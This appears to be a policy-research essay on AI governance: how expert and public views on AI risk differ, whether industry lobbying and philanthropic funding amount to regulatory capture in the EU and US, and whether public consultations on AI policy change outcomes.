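Deferring to experts is difficult when they give very different answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher estimates than the rest. A government that followed the most worried researchers would therefore plan for a greater risk than one that followed the typical researcher.

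In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misunderstandings with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. Assuming practical precautions, they gave five risks a chance that high.

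If those 18 risks were independent, the estimates would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The implied chance is lower because the categories overlap. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under two of them. Still, few of the experts would probably have given such a high figure if asked directly. The estimates are more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues say that the 10% line has no objective significance.

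The study also shows how a value judgement can enter an estimate. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Taken literally, that equates one life with $100,000, whereas US agencies commonly use more than $10 million when weighing the benefits of safety rules. The researchers acknowledge that their categories may not be equivalent. They needed a common scale, but they could not work out from computer science how to weigh deaths against money.

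### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024.

| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
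| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public agree about bias and almost agree about inaccurate information, but they disagree widely about jobs. The experts may know more about what AI can do, but most of them expect to gain from it, so they may pay less attention to people who expect to lose. Both groups were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

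Experts' views also differ by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A government that appoints mostly industry experts to a panel will probably hear a more favourable account of the industry.

The public's concerns extend beyond everyday harms. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of 330 Americans with interviews of 100 influential people in AI, chosen by Time magazine. The public feared losing control of AI, while the influential people emphasised regulation. The researchers suggest that the influential people wanted to distract from their plans to make money, but published interviews can't establish a motive. The comparison is also uneven, because Time's reporters tailored their questions to each person's work.

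### The democratic reply

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, argued in her 2003 essay "Technologies of Humility" that governments rely too heavily on expert prediction. An expert's forecast answers only the question asked, and it can hide the choices behind that question. She wanted governments also to ask who had framed the problem, who was most vulnerable and who would gain or lose. The California report, for example, addressed its question carefully, but that question left out jobs, the subject on which the public and the experts differ most. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI's users and the general public the most vulnerable to its risks, which gives ordinary people a strong claim to help choose the questions.

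The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a large, varied group can make better decisions than a few experts, because its members make different mistakes. Part of her case rests on a formula from the social scientist Scott Page:

(error of the group's average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their guesses

Suppose the right answer is 10. Three experts with the same training all guess 13. Three citizens guess 5, 10 and 18. The citizens' guesses are off by more on average, but their mean is 11, which is closer to the right answer than the experts' 13.

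An expert can answer that averaging works only if some people guess too high and others too low. If a popular film has convinced all three citizens that a danger is greater than it is, they might guess 15, 16 and 17, and their average of 16 would be worse than the experts' 13. Most people also have no basis for guessing whether a particular model could help design a virus, and a larger group of them would know no more. Landemore's supporters can reply that citizens could question specialists before deciding, though the citizens would then depend partly on who chose the specialists.

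A more modest answer is that the public or its representatives would decide how much risk to accept, and experts would judge whether a given model exceeded that level. In practice the two jobs overlap, for example in choosing a compute threshold or defining a catastrophe. Experts can reduce this problem by publishing the assumptions behind their figures, so that people who would weigh deaths and money differently can see how the answer would change.

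## When does private access become regulatory capture?

Private access becomes regulatory capture when it moves policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of those with access. In AI policy, the access is easier to prove than the harm. Companies met European officials far more often than anyone else while the EU was writing its AI Act, but they won only some of what they asked for. Philanthropists who fund AI safety have paid for staff close to the people who write American laws, but their critics have not shown that the resulting policies hurt the public. Private dealings between AI companies and the US National Security Agency (NSA) are the hardest to judge, because most of the evidence is secret.

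### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. For instance, a large firm can pay for an expensive licence that a small one can't afford. Most people who mention capture in debates about AI still mean this.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This also covers cases where companies weaken or prevent a rule. It excludes bad policies that officials devised by themselves and good policies that companies lobbied for.

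They adapted it partly from the work of Daniel Carpenter, who warned against treating every rule that suits a group as capture. For example, airlines favour strict aircraft inspections partly because crashes frighten customers away, but passengers benefit too. Carpenter expects anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from it and that the group's actions plausibly caused much of the change.

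Regulatory capture is hard to identify in AI policy partly because experts name different goals for regulation. In 17 interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first may therefore see capture in a rule that someone else considers basic safety.

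### Agendas, information, outlook and jobs

The experts described agenda-setting as an important channel of company influence in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. They cited influence through academics in ten, control of information in nine, and the status of company experts and executives in seven. Only four experts pointed to donations and gifts, the channel most like bribery.

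A company sets the agenda when it persuades officials to work on some problems rather than others. It may argue that regulation would help China win a race, or publish its own safety policy, which then becomes the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than officials do, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

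Companies control information mainly by withholding it. One expert cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also publicise only flattering examples of how people use AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge among the reasons AI is prone to capture, along with rapid change and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

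A shared outlook can influence officials without any exchange of favours. One European expert thought some politicians adopted executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another had heard executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that people who really build AI aren't afraid of it.

Jobs create a more concrete incentive, because an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be agreeable years before leaving government. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. One expected more of them once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules.

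Useful advice also reaches policymakers through these channels, so their use alone doesn't establish capture. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The study is limited because it excluded current employees of the companies that develop general-purpose models and looked only at industry. Philanthropists can use most of these channels too, and Wei held a fellowship at RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded.

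In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025 and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. This is good evidence that companies often try to influence governments. But journalists report the most striking episodes, and a news story rarely shows what the policy would have been without that influence.

### How companies lobbied over the AI Act

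Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Of these, 84 (about 87%) were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society groups and one was with academics. The group published its count in November, so it doesn't cover the full year. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed put industry's share for 2023 at 77%, a figure they trace to the same group's later work.

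The imbalance was smaller in the European Parliament. Members reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and two thirds of them (185) were with industry, up from 56% in the previous four years. The busiest month was March, when members proposed duties for general-purpose AI.

AI is similar to other policy areas in this respect. Euronews (2026) reported research on climate and industrial policy in which 90% of the Commission's lobbying meetings involved corporate interests and 8% involved civil society. The figures for AI therefore reflect how Brussels normally works at least as much as any special power of AI companies. They also don't cover what was said in the meetings.

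The companies' own papers are better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Both opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording beside each institution's draft and gave reasons for changing dozens of articles, a document few charities could afford to produce.

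The group concluded that the companies had largely prevented the rules these models needed. This conclusion was premature, because negotiators did not settle the text until the following month. Google and Microsoft failed to get the summary of training data removed, and Google failed to limit the rules to high-risk uses. The companies had more success opposing testing by independent experts, since the Act allows developers to test their models internally.

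Even that success may not be due to the companies alone. The US government had also suggested weakening the requirement for independence, and France wanted lighter rules to protect its own AI industry. The companies probably influenced the text, but calling the result capture also assumes that the public needed compulsory outside testing and that lobbying was the main reason it did not get it.

### Who drafted the Code of Practice?

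The argument then moved to the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* calls civil society's role "Potemkin participation", meaning it was for show, and describes a private meeting between Google and the Commission in January 2025.

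The unequal roles come from the Act, which lets the Commission's AI Office invite developers to help draw up codes of practice, whereas civil society groups and academics "may support the process". A practical argument for this difference is that developers know which tests they can run and will have to follow the code. But any regulated industry could make the same argument, and companies are unlikely to point out which tests they would prefer to avoid.

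Corporate Europe Observatory also presents the code as a voluntary replacement for binding rules. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it explains are part of the Act and bind companies that don't sign.

The result was mixed for the companies. The final code, published in July 2025, calls for independent outside experts to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Microsoft had tried to keep such experts out of the Act two years earlier. Meta refused to sign the code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to. The Commission published successive drafts, which show what changed, but researchers would need the companies' private comments to find out why.

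### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Companies can also use their safety research to argue that they need less regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company can avoid a law, by making it harder to enforce or by doing something similar that the law doesn't cover, or it can try to change the law. Yew and Judge think AI techniques can serve both purposes. Encrypting data may help a company argue that privacy law no longer applies. Safety tests and voluntary commitments can persuade officials to leave the standards to the industry.

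In 2023 OpenAI called methods for testing AI "nascent" and told the US government that it should concentrate on improving them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument about a California safety bill in 2024. He said the immaturity of the tests was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Both companies were right that the science was immature. In 2025, California's own experts found no agreement on which tests to trust. Yew and Judge do not say the techniques fail to protect people, and their analysis is better at showing how a company could use an argument than why the company made it. A better test of motive is whether a company that calls the science immature also supports rules that would improve it.

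In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests every six months, with public reports on the findings, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. The version OpenAI endorsed did not include these provisions.

Both companies warned officials about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei argues that developers cannot withdraw an open model or update its safeguards once it is public. He is right, but restrictions would also remove cheaper competitors to his company's products, which makes this the case closest to the one Stigler described. Critics, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the companies' warnings potential regulatory capture. Sacks is a venture capitalist with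 interests of his own, and Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes accuse one another of capture for commercial reasons. Restricting only the open models that fail a test for dangerous biological knowledge would be much easier to defend than restricting all of them.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the broader accusation that company heads recognized the power of talk about extinction and used it to distract politicians from other harms. It presents this as the most likely explanation but offers no proof of a plan. Scientists with no stake in the companies gave the same warnings, and some campaigners who took the warnings seriously, such as ControlAI, now want to ban what the companies are trying to build.

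### The NSA and the encryption discoveries

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, private talks with the US government began in the summer of 2026, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted a small team, in close contact with the agency, to do any further research.

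On 2 December, the government warned the public in two notices that were hard to reconcile, both quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

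Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

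The companies had extraordinary access and helped decide what the public would learn about their own discoveries. They also know which systems are weak, while most banks and hospitals do not. Both companies expect to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027. But releasing details could help attackers before others have time to switch, which is a good reason for secrecy. A pause would also have restricted the companies' research, whereas captured regulators usually relax their demands.

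The longer-term danger is that officials could be too lenient with AI companies, or favour one over its rivals, and outsiders would be unable to tell. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the cooperation. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may sometimes want to keep a weakness secret when the public would be safer if everyone fixed it.

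### Do outside-paid fellows have a conflict of interest?

Groups outside the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, lawyers, healthcare and media companies among the groups that might try to steer a regulator because AI threatens their interests. The philanthropists who fund AI safety have fewer obvious financial interests, but they have strong views about policy.

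The best-known charge against the AI fellows in Washington comes from a Politico investigation. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) warned that the network around Open Philanthropy could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies it had ties to. Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO objected that the fellows were working on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Washington Examiner quoted him describing the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress".

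That description is too simple, since the main funder, Open Philanthropy, was a foundation and not a company. But it did have ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Strict regulation might cost an Anthropic investor money, or make him richer if it hurt rivals more. Moskovitz's financial interest therefore doesn't clearly favour one policy, and his beliefs about AI's dangers are a likelier source of bias.

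Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that his organisation was separate from Horizon, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. This defence is stronger for the later fellows than for the first class, which Open Philanthropy funded under its own name. Horizon's own defence is that it does not take policy positions and that the host offices control the fellows' work.

These replies address the charge that the funder gives orders, but there could still be bias in who applies. Ties between organisations also make independence harder to judge. Jason Matheny of RAND, for instance, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Still, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical staff sometimes make offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, the fellows could weaken the strict rules that critics expect them to promote.

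Other donors also fund fellows who work in government. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was a main backer of a programme at the Federation of American Scientists that placed at least 24 fellows in government posts, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Any objection on principle to Horizon's fellows applies to these fellows as well.

### Would licensing entrench large firms?

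Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued in the Politico investigation that Open Philanthropy favoured a licensing system that would protect the large companies in its network. She said that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would strengthen existing monopolies.

Fixed costs partly support her argument. Suppose a licence costs every company $10 million a year in staff and testing. That is 1% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $20 million. A threshold can protect the smaller company by exempting its models. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the concern was misplaced for models that cost a billion dollars to train, because that cost already keeps small firms out. This reasoning becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper and an unchanged threshold covers more ordinary models.

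In early 2024, a second expert doubted that AI companies wanted to build such barriers, because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. The companies now have far more business to protect. Open-weight developers could not comply with a licence that required the power to withdraw a model after release, however much they spent.

Raji's charge concerns compulsory licensing, which the US government hasn't adopted. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's required licences, so there is no captured licensing system to cite. Bills now in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models, which makes her warning more relevant. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by keeping fees low for smaller firms and updating the threshold.

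### One dominant funder

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology and culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that by November 2025 Weiss-Blatt had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. Weiss-Blatt calls the field a top-down movement. Sacks went further and said the money had made Americans distrust AI.

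Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. It did not address how much of the field depends on its funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was more fragmented than its critics believe. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise. His point about fragmentation is a good reply to Sacks but a weaker one to Weiss-Blatt, because many separate groups can still depend on the same donor.

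The funding totals are easy to misread. Weiss-Blatt's newer funding map, from October 2026, combines past grants with projections, so its total includes money that has not been spent. A rival tally by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, puts past spending by a network around Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of that report deceptive. By the Bull Moose Project's figures, candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations received about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on persuading elite institutions.

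Future donations are even less certain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year but said it depended on two stock market listings. If AI companies' shares pay for safety work, the donors will have a growing financial interest in the industry they want governments to regulate.

When one funder dominates a field, it may support the think tank that proposes a rule, the fellow who advises a senator on it and the group that later assesses it. Their three endorsements would then look more independent than they are. Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but a second investigation would be more useful if its funding came from outside the same network.

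The funder dominates AI safety but not AI lobbying in general. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to research cited by Wei and colleagues. In Europe, the technology sector's lobbying budgets reached €113 million by 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

### What disclosure, funding rules and open records would reveal

| Case | Disclosure of contacts | Funding rules | Open records |
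|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and the European Commission | Shows who met whom, but not what they said | Could pay for civil society groups to take part | Can reveal minutes and company papers, if officials kept them |
| AI companies and the NSA | Could show when talks took place and which companies took part | Would change little, since access depends on expertise | Would reveal little, because of secrecy exemptions |
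| Philanthropy-funded fellows | Shows who pays whom, more fully in the Senate than in the House | Could remove the sponsor by using public money | Can cover fellows in federal agencies, but not in Congress |

Disclosure in Brussels has improved. Kergueno (2025) announced in *New data, more corporate access?* that a public database of EU lobbying would include meetings with the Commission's managers as well as its top officials. Managers often supervise the drafting, so their meetings may matter more than a commissioner's.

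Outsiders need documents to learn what people said in private meetings. In May 2023, Vranken (2023), writing for Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the European Commission for all correspondence about the AI Act that three of its units had exchanged with outside organisations since January. Such requests work only if officials keep records. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2024 after a complaint that the Commission did not always keep minutes of high-level meetings with lobbyists. Members of the European Parliament don't have to release records of their meetings.

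Public funding for congressional fellows would solve more than disclosure would. Wei and colleagues recommend independent sources of funding and more technical expertise inside government. At Horizon's standard salary of $130,000, Congress could pay a hundred specialists for $13 million a year, plus benefits and training. Congressional offices would still choose people whose views they liked, but donors would not pay their salaries. Until Congress provides that money, the House could adopt the Senate's reporting rules, and both chambers could publish fellows' sponsors and subjects in one searchable list. Horizon could also name the original donors behind the charitable funds that support it.

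None of this would work for the encryption discoveries, because full disclosure might cause the harm officials want to prevent. People with security clearance, such as members of the congressional intelligence committees or the NSA's inspector general, would have to do the checking. They could examine which models the government held back and whether it applied the same standard to every company, then publish their conclusions without describing the weaknesses.

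## Do written consultations change AI policy?

Written consultations sometimes change the details of a policy but rarely its main direction. American agencies adopt some of the wording that commenters suggest for their rules. But more than 9,000 individuals answered the White House's call for views on its AI Action Plan in 2025, and although nearly all of them raised copyright, the plan did not mention it. Britain has the best example of a mass response that may have changed a government's policy. Ministers there dropped their preferred policy on AI and copyright after most of the 11,520 responses opposed it.

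### From submission to final text

Officials usually remove duplicates and off-topic comments, sort the rest by subject and write a summary, which may be all that the policy's drafters read. The drafters then decide what to change, and the government may publish its reasons. A point can be lost at any of these stages, and outsiders can often see only the original comments and the final text.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking gives commenters the strongest protection in US law, because the agency must both consider and respond to significant comments. Levin (2025) writes in the Yale Law Journal Forum that courts long treated the response requirement as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, but about a decade ago the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty. A company that thinks an agency ignored its comment can therefore challenge the rule in court.

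*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found that comments from individuals and organised interests differed greatly. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organisations often sent enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" in case of a later lawsuit.

A request for information, such as the calls for comments on open models and on the AI Action Plan, does not legally require officials to consider the comments they receive. Commenters had little legal recourse if officials ignored them.

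### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared three governments' consultations on AI, including the one on open models by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of those public) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
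| Firms and trade associations | 136 | 39 | 18, from the whole private sector |
| Non-profit groups | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Time allowed | Two months in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Feedback | A report linking comments to planned actions | A report that mentioned the consultation | A final text that did not mark any changes |

None of the three governments advertised widely, and far less than 1% of each country's population took part. The materials were also hard to use. The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

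Colombia published the final version six days after the comment deadline, which left time to correct details but hardly enough to reconsider the plan. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final text kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked the public.

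In Australia, the government answered suggestions from respondents including the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council and an anonymous individual. Many respondents had asked for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group that worked on designing guardrails until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy in response to comments. That conclusion seems slightly harsh on Australia, although a temporary group is a modest result.

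It is harder to tell whether comments influenced the American outcome. The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. The 81 anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, but the agency might have made the same recommendation without their comments.

People seem to expect little from consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which an average of 32% of people across member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

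### Who answered the call on the AI Action Plan?

The White House's request for comments was open from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses in the official index, *Comments Received in Response to*. It had already removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses (93%), according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP used AI to sort the responses. About 95% of the individuals' comments concerned copyright, and many focused on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of them to be extremely short, negative and without substance. It built its database of policy ideas from 4,784 recommendations in 721 organisations' submissions.

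In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) also used an AI model, which they told to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague. It discarded 485 responses, less than 5% of the total, while IFP's judgement would exclude more than 8,000. The two teams read the same comments, so the difference must lie mainly in what they counted as substance. A designer who writes two sentences asking the government to stop companies from training on her work without permission states a clear preference but doesn't tell an official how to write the law.

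Even the looser filter excluded some opinions, including a comment that AI "has no place in the future of America". Carvão and colleagues explain that such comments offered nothing constructive or actionable. They don't help improve a plan for AI dominance, but they are some evidence of whether people want one.

Their "civil society" category is a poor measure of what charities and campaign groups wanted, because its 9,318 comments include those from individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The 45 submissions that the team read closely are more useful for comparing what different groups asked for.

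### What each group wanted and what the plan adopted

The White House published its 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The table combines the IAPP's findings with the requests that Carvão and colleagues recorded before the plan came out.

| Group | Main requests | What the plan did |
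|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | Federal preemption of state AI laws | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Amazon and Microsoft | More investment in energy and computing | Promised a better power grid and faster permits for data centres |
| Venture capital firms | Light regulation and less liability for developers | Added no binding guardrails and ordered a review of earlier consumer protection cases |
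| Anthropic | Compulsory tests for national security risks; stricter export controls | Supported testing without requiring it and gave export controls high priority |
| Universities | Money for research and AI education | Backed both, with few details on funding |
| Civil rights and digital rights groups | Bias audits, public oversight and ways to seek redress | Set no rules for high-risk uses and told officials to remove diversity from a risk framework |
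| Individuals | Protection of creative work from AI training | Did not mention copyright |

Industry did better than civil rights groups, and individuals did worst. But industry was divided, so no plan could have satisfied every company. Meta opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on exporting some model weights. Companies also failed to get a law overriding state laws, which only Congress could pass.

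OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for preemption of state AI laws. The IAPP nevertheless treats the pressure on states as mainly the administration's idea, because it was not among the major themes in the 755 comments. But the number of commenters who raised an idea is a poor guide to where officials got it, because a rare request can still come from the companies with the best access to the White House.

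Organisations made 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of risk from frontier AI, roughly one in eight of the total. They asked for standard tests, incident reporting and a well-funded government testing body. The plan supported testing and research into how models work but imposed no duty on developers. Carvão and colleagues found that companies did little to advocate for safety, with the notable exception of Anthropic.

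The match between industry's requests and the plan is weak evidence that the comments influenced it. Trump's order of January 2025 had already set the goal of American dominance in AI. The government then asked for comments on how to achieve this without "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Companies that wanted fewer rules were therefore proposing what the government had asked for, unlike artists who wanted stronger copyright. Some of the popular requests were also uncontroversial. For example, 755 organisations suggested training in AI skills, but Biden's order had promoted this too, so Trump's officials would probably have included it anyway.

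The IAPP compared broad themes rather than wording, so its analysis can't trace a proposal to a particular submission. It also can't separate the effect of a company's written comment from that of its meetings.

The plan's silence on copyright was not a complete victory for the companies either. In his speech on the plan, Trump said copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, but the plan left the law as it was. That suited a developer that could afford to defend itself in court better than an illustrator who would have to pay to sue.

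### How individuals drop out of the record

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence people give American officials about AI. Their method also shows how many public comments can become a much smaller set from organisations.

The researchers found 208 federal notices that mentioned AI and kept 40 dockets, or case files, that were mainly about AI and had led to some official response. These dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work had suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of the removed comments. Most of the rest were form letters, with a median length of 113 words.

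The length rule left 3,246 comments. Removing near-identical comments, unreadable files and supporting documents cut another 582, leaving 2,664. The length rule accounted for about 95% of the removals.

Before filtering, individuals wrote at least 61% of the comments. Afterwards, business was the largest group, with 709 comments, so individuals could have written no more than 27%. The collection includes comments from NITRD's website and probably contains the responses on the Action Plan. If so, many of the individuals filtered out were artists and writers worried about copyright.

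The near-identical comments came from campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments in which an animator and a small-business owner both call themselves "an everyday American" and make almost the same complaint about AI companies. Deleting one of these doesn't affect a researcher who is counting citations, but an official who wants to know how many people object needs somebody to record the number first.

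The legal scholar Nina Mendelson has argued that agencies should take such comments seriously as expressions of what the public wants. But the people who write in are not a representative sample. Ten thousand angry comments can mean that ten thousand people care a great deal about an issue, or that a campaign made it easy to send a letter. A survey is a better way to find out what everyone else thinks.

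Agencies increasingly use software to sort comments, and at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse them, according to Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*. The researchers also asked several older language models to write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules. Only 5.1% of the points made by one of them, GPT-5 mini, opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of the points made by people. Most models agreed least often with labour unions. The experiment did not test how models sort comments, but people who let a model draft their objections may send milder ones than they intended.

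### Who supplies the evidence?

Among the submissions that Tran and colleagues kept, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies did in comments of equal length, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Individuals cited about 40% fewer than companies. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as companies.

These results are awkward for companies that call for "evidence-based" policy, and they count against the idea that industry captures regulators by overwhelming them with technical comments. But a company that can explain its views to a minister in person has less need to cite sources in a written submission. Companies may also be leaving the formal argument to trade associations, which usually speak for them and cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did.

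Much of the evidence that commenters cited was their own work. Just 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55% of these self-citations. When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, although such papers are common in AI and every group relied on them.

Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as honest brokers, Pielke's term for experts who widen a government's choices, and companies as issue advocates. The citation counts don't justify these labels, because a campaign group can cite thirty papers that all support one policy, and a company can describe several workable options without citing anything. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and acknowledge that they don't know what effect the citations had on officials.

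### How often do agencies change their rules?

Studies of American rulemaking in general give some idea of what comments can achieve, but their percentages measure different things and are easy to confuse.

| Study | What it counted | How often the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Agencies' citations of comments in 854 rules | About one third of the time |
| Spangher and colleagues | Comments matched to provisions that the agency modified | 10.8% had their wording adopted, and 11.8% had their point adopted in other words |
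| Spangher and colleagues | Comments matched to provisions that the agency added | 26% and 32% |
| *When Will They Listen?* | Issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects | 42% |

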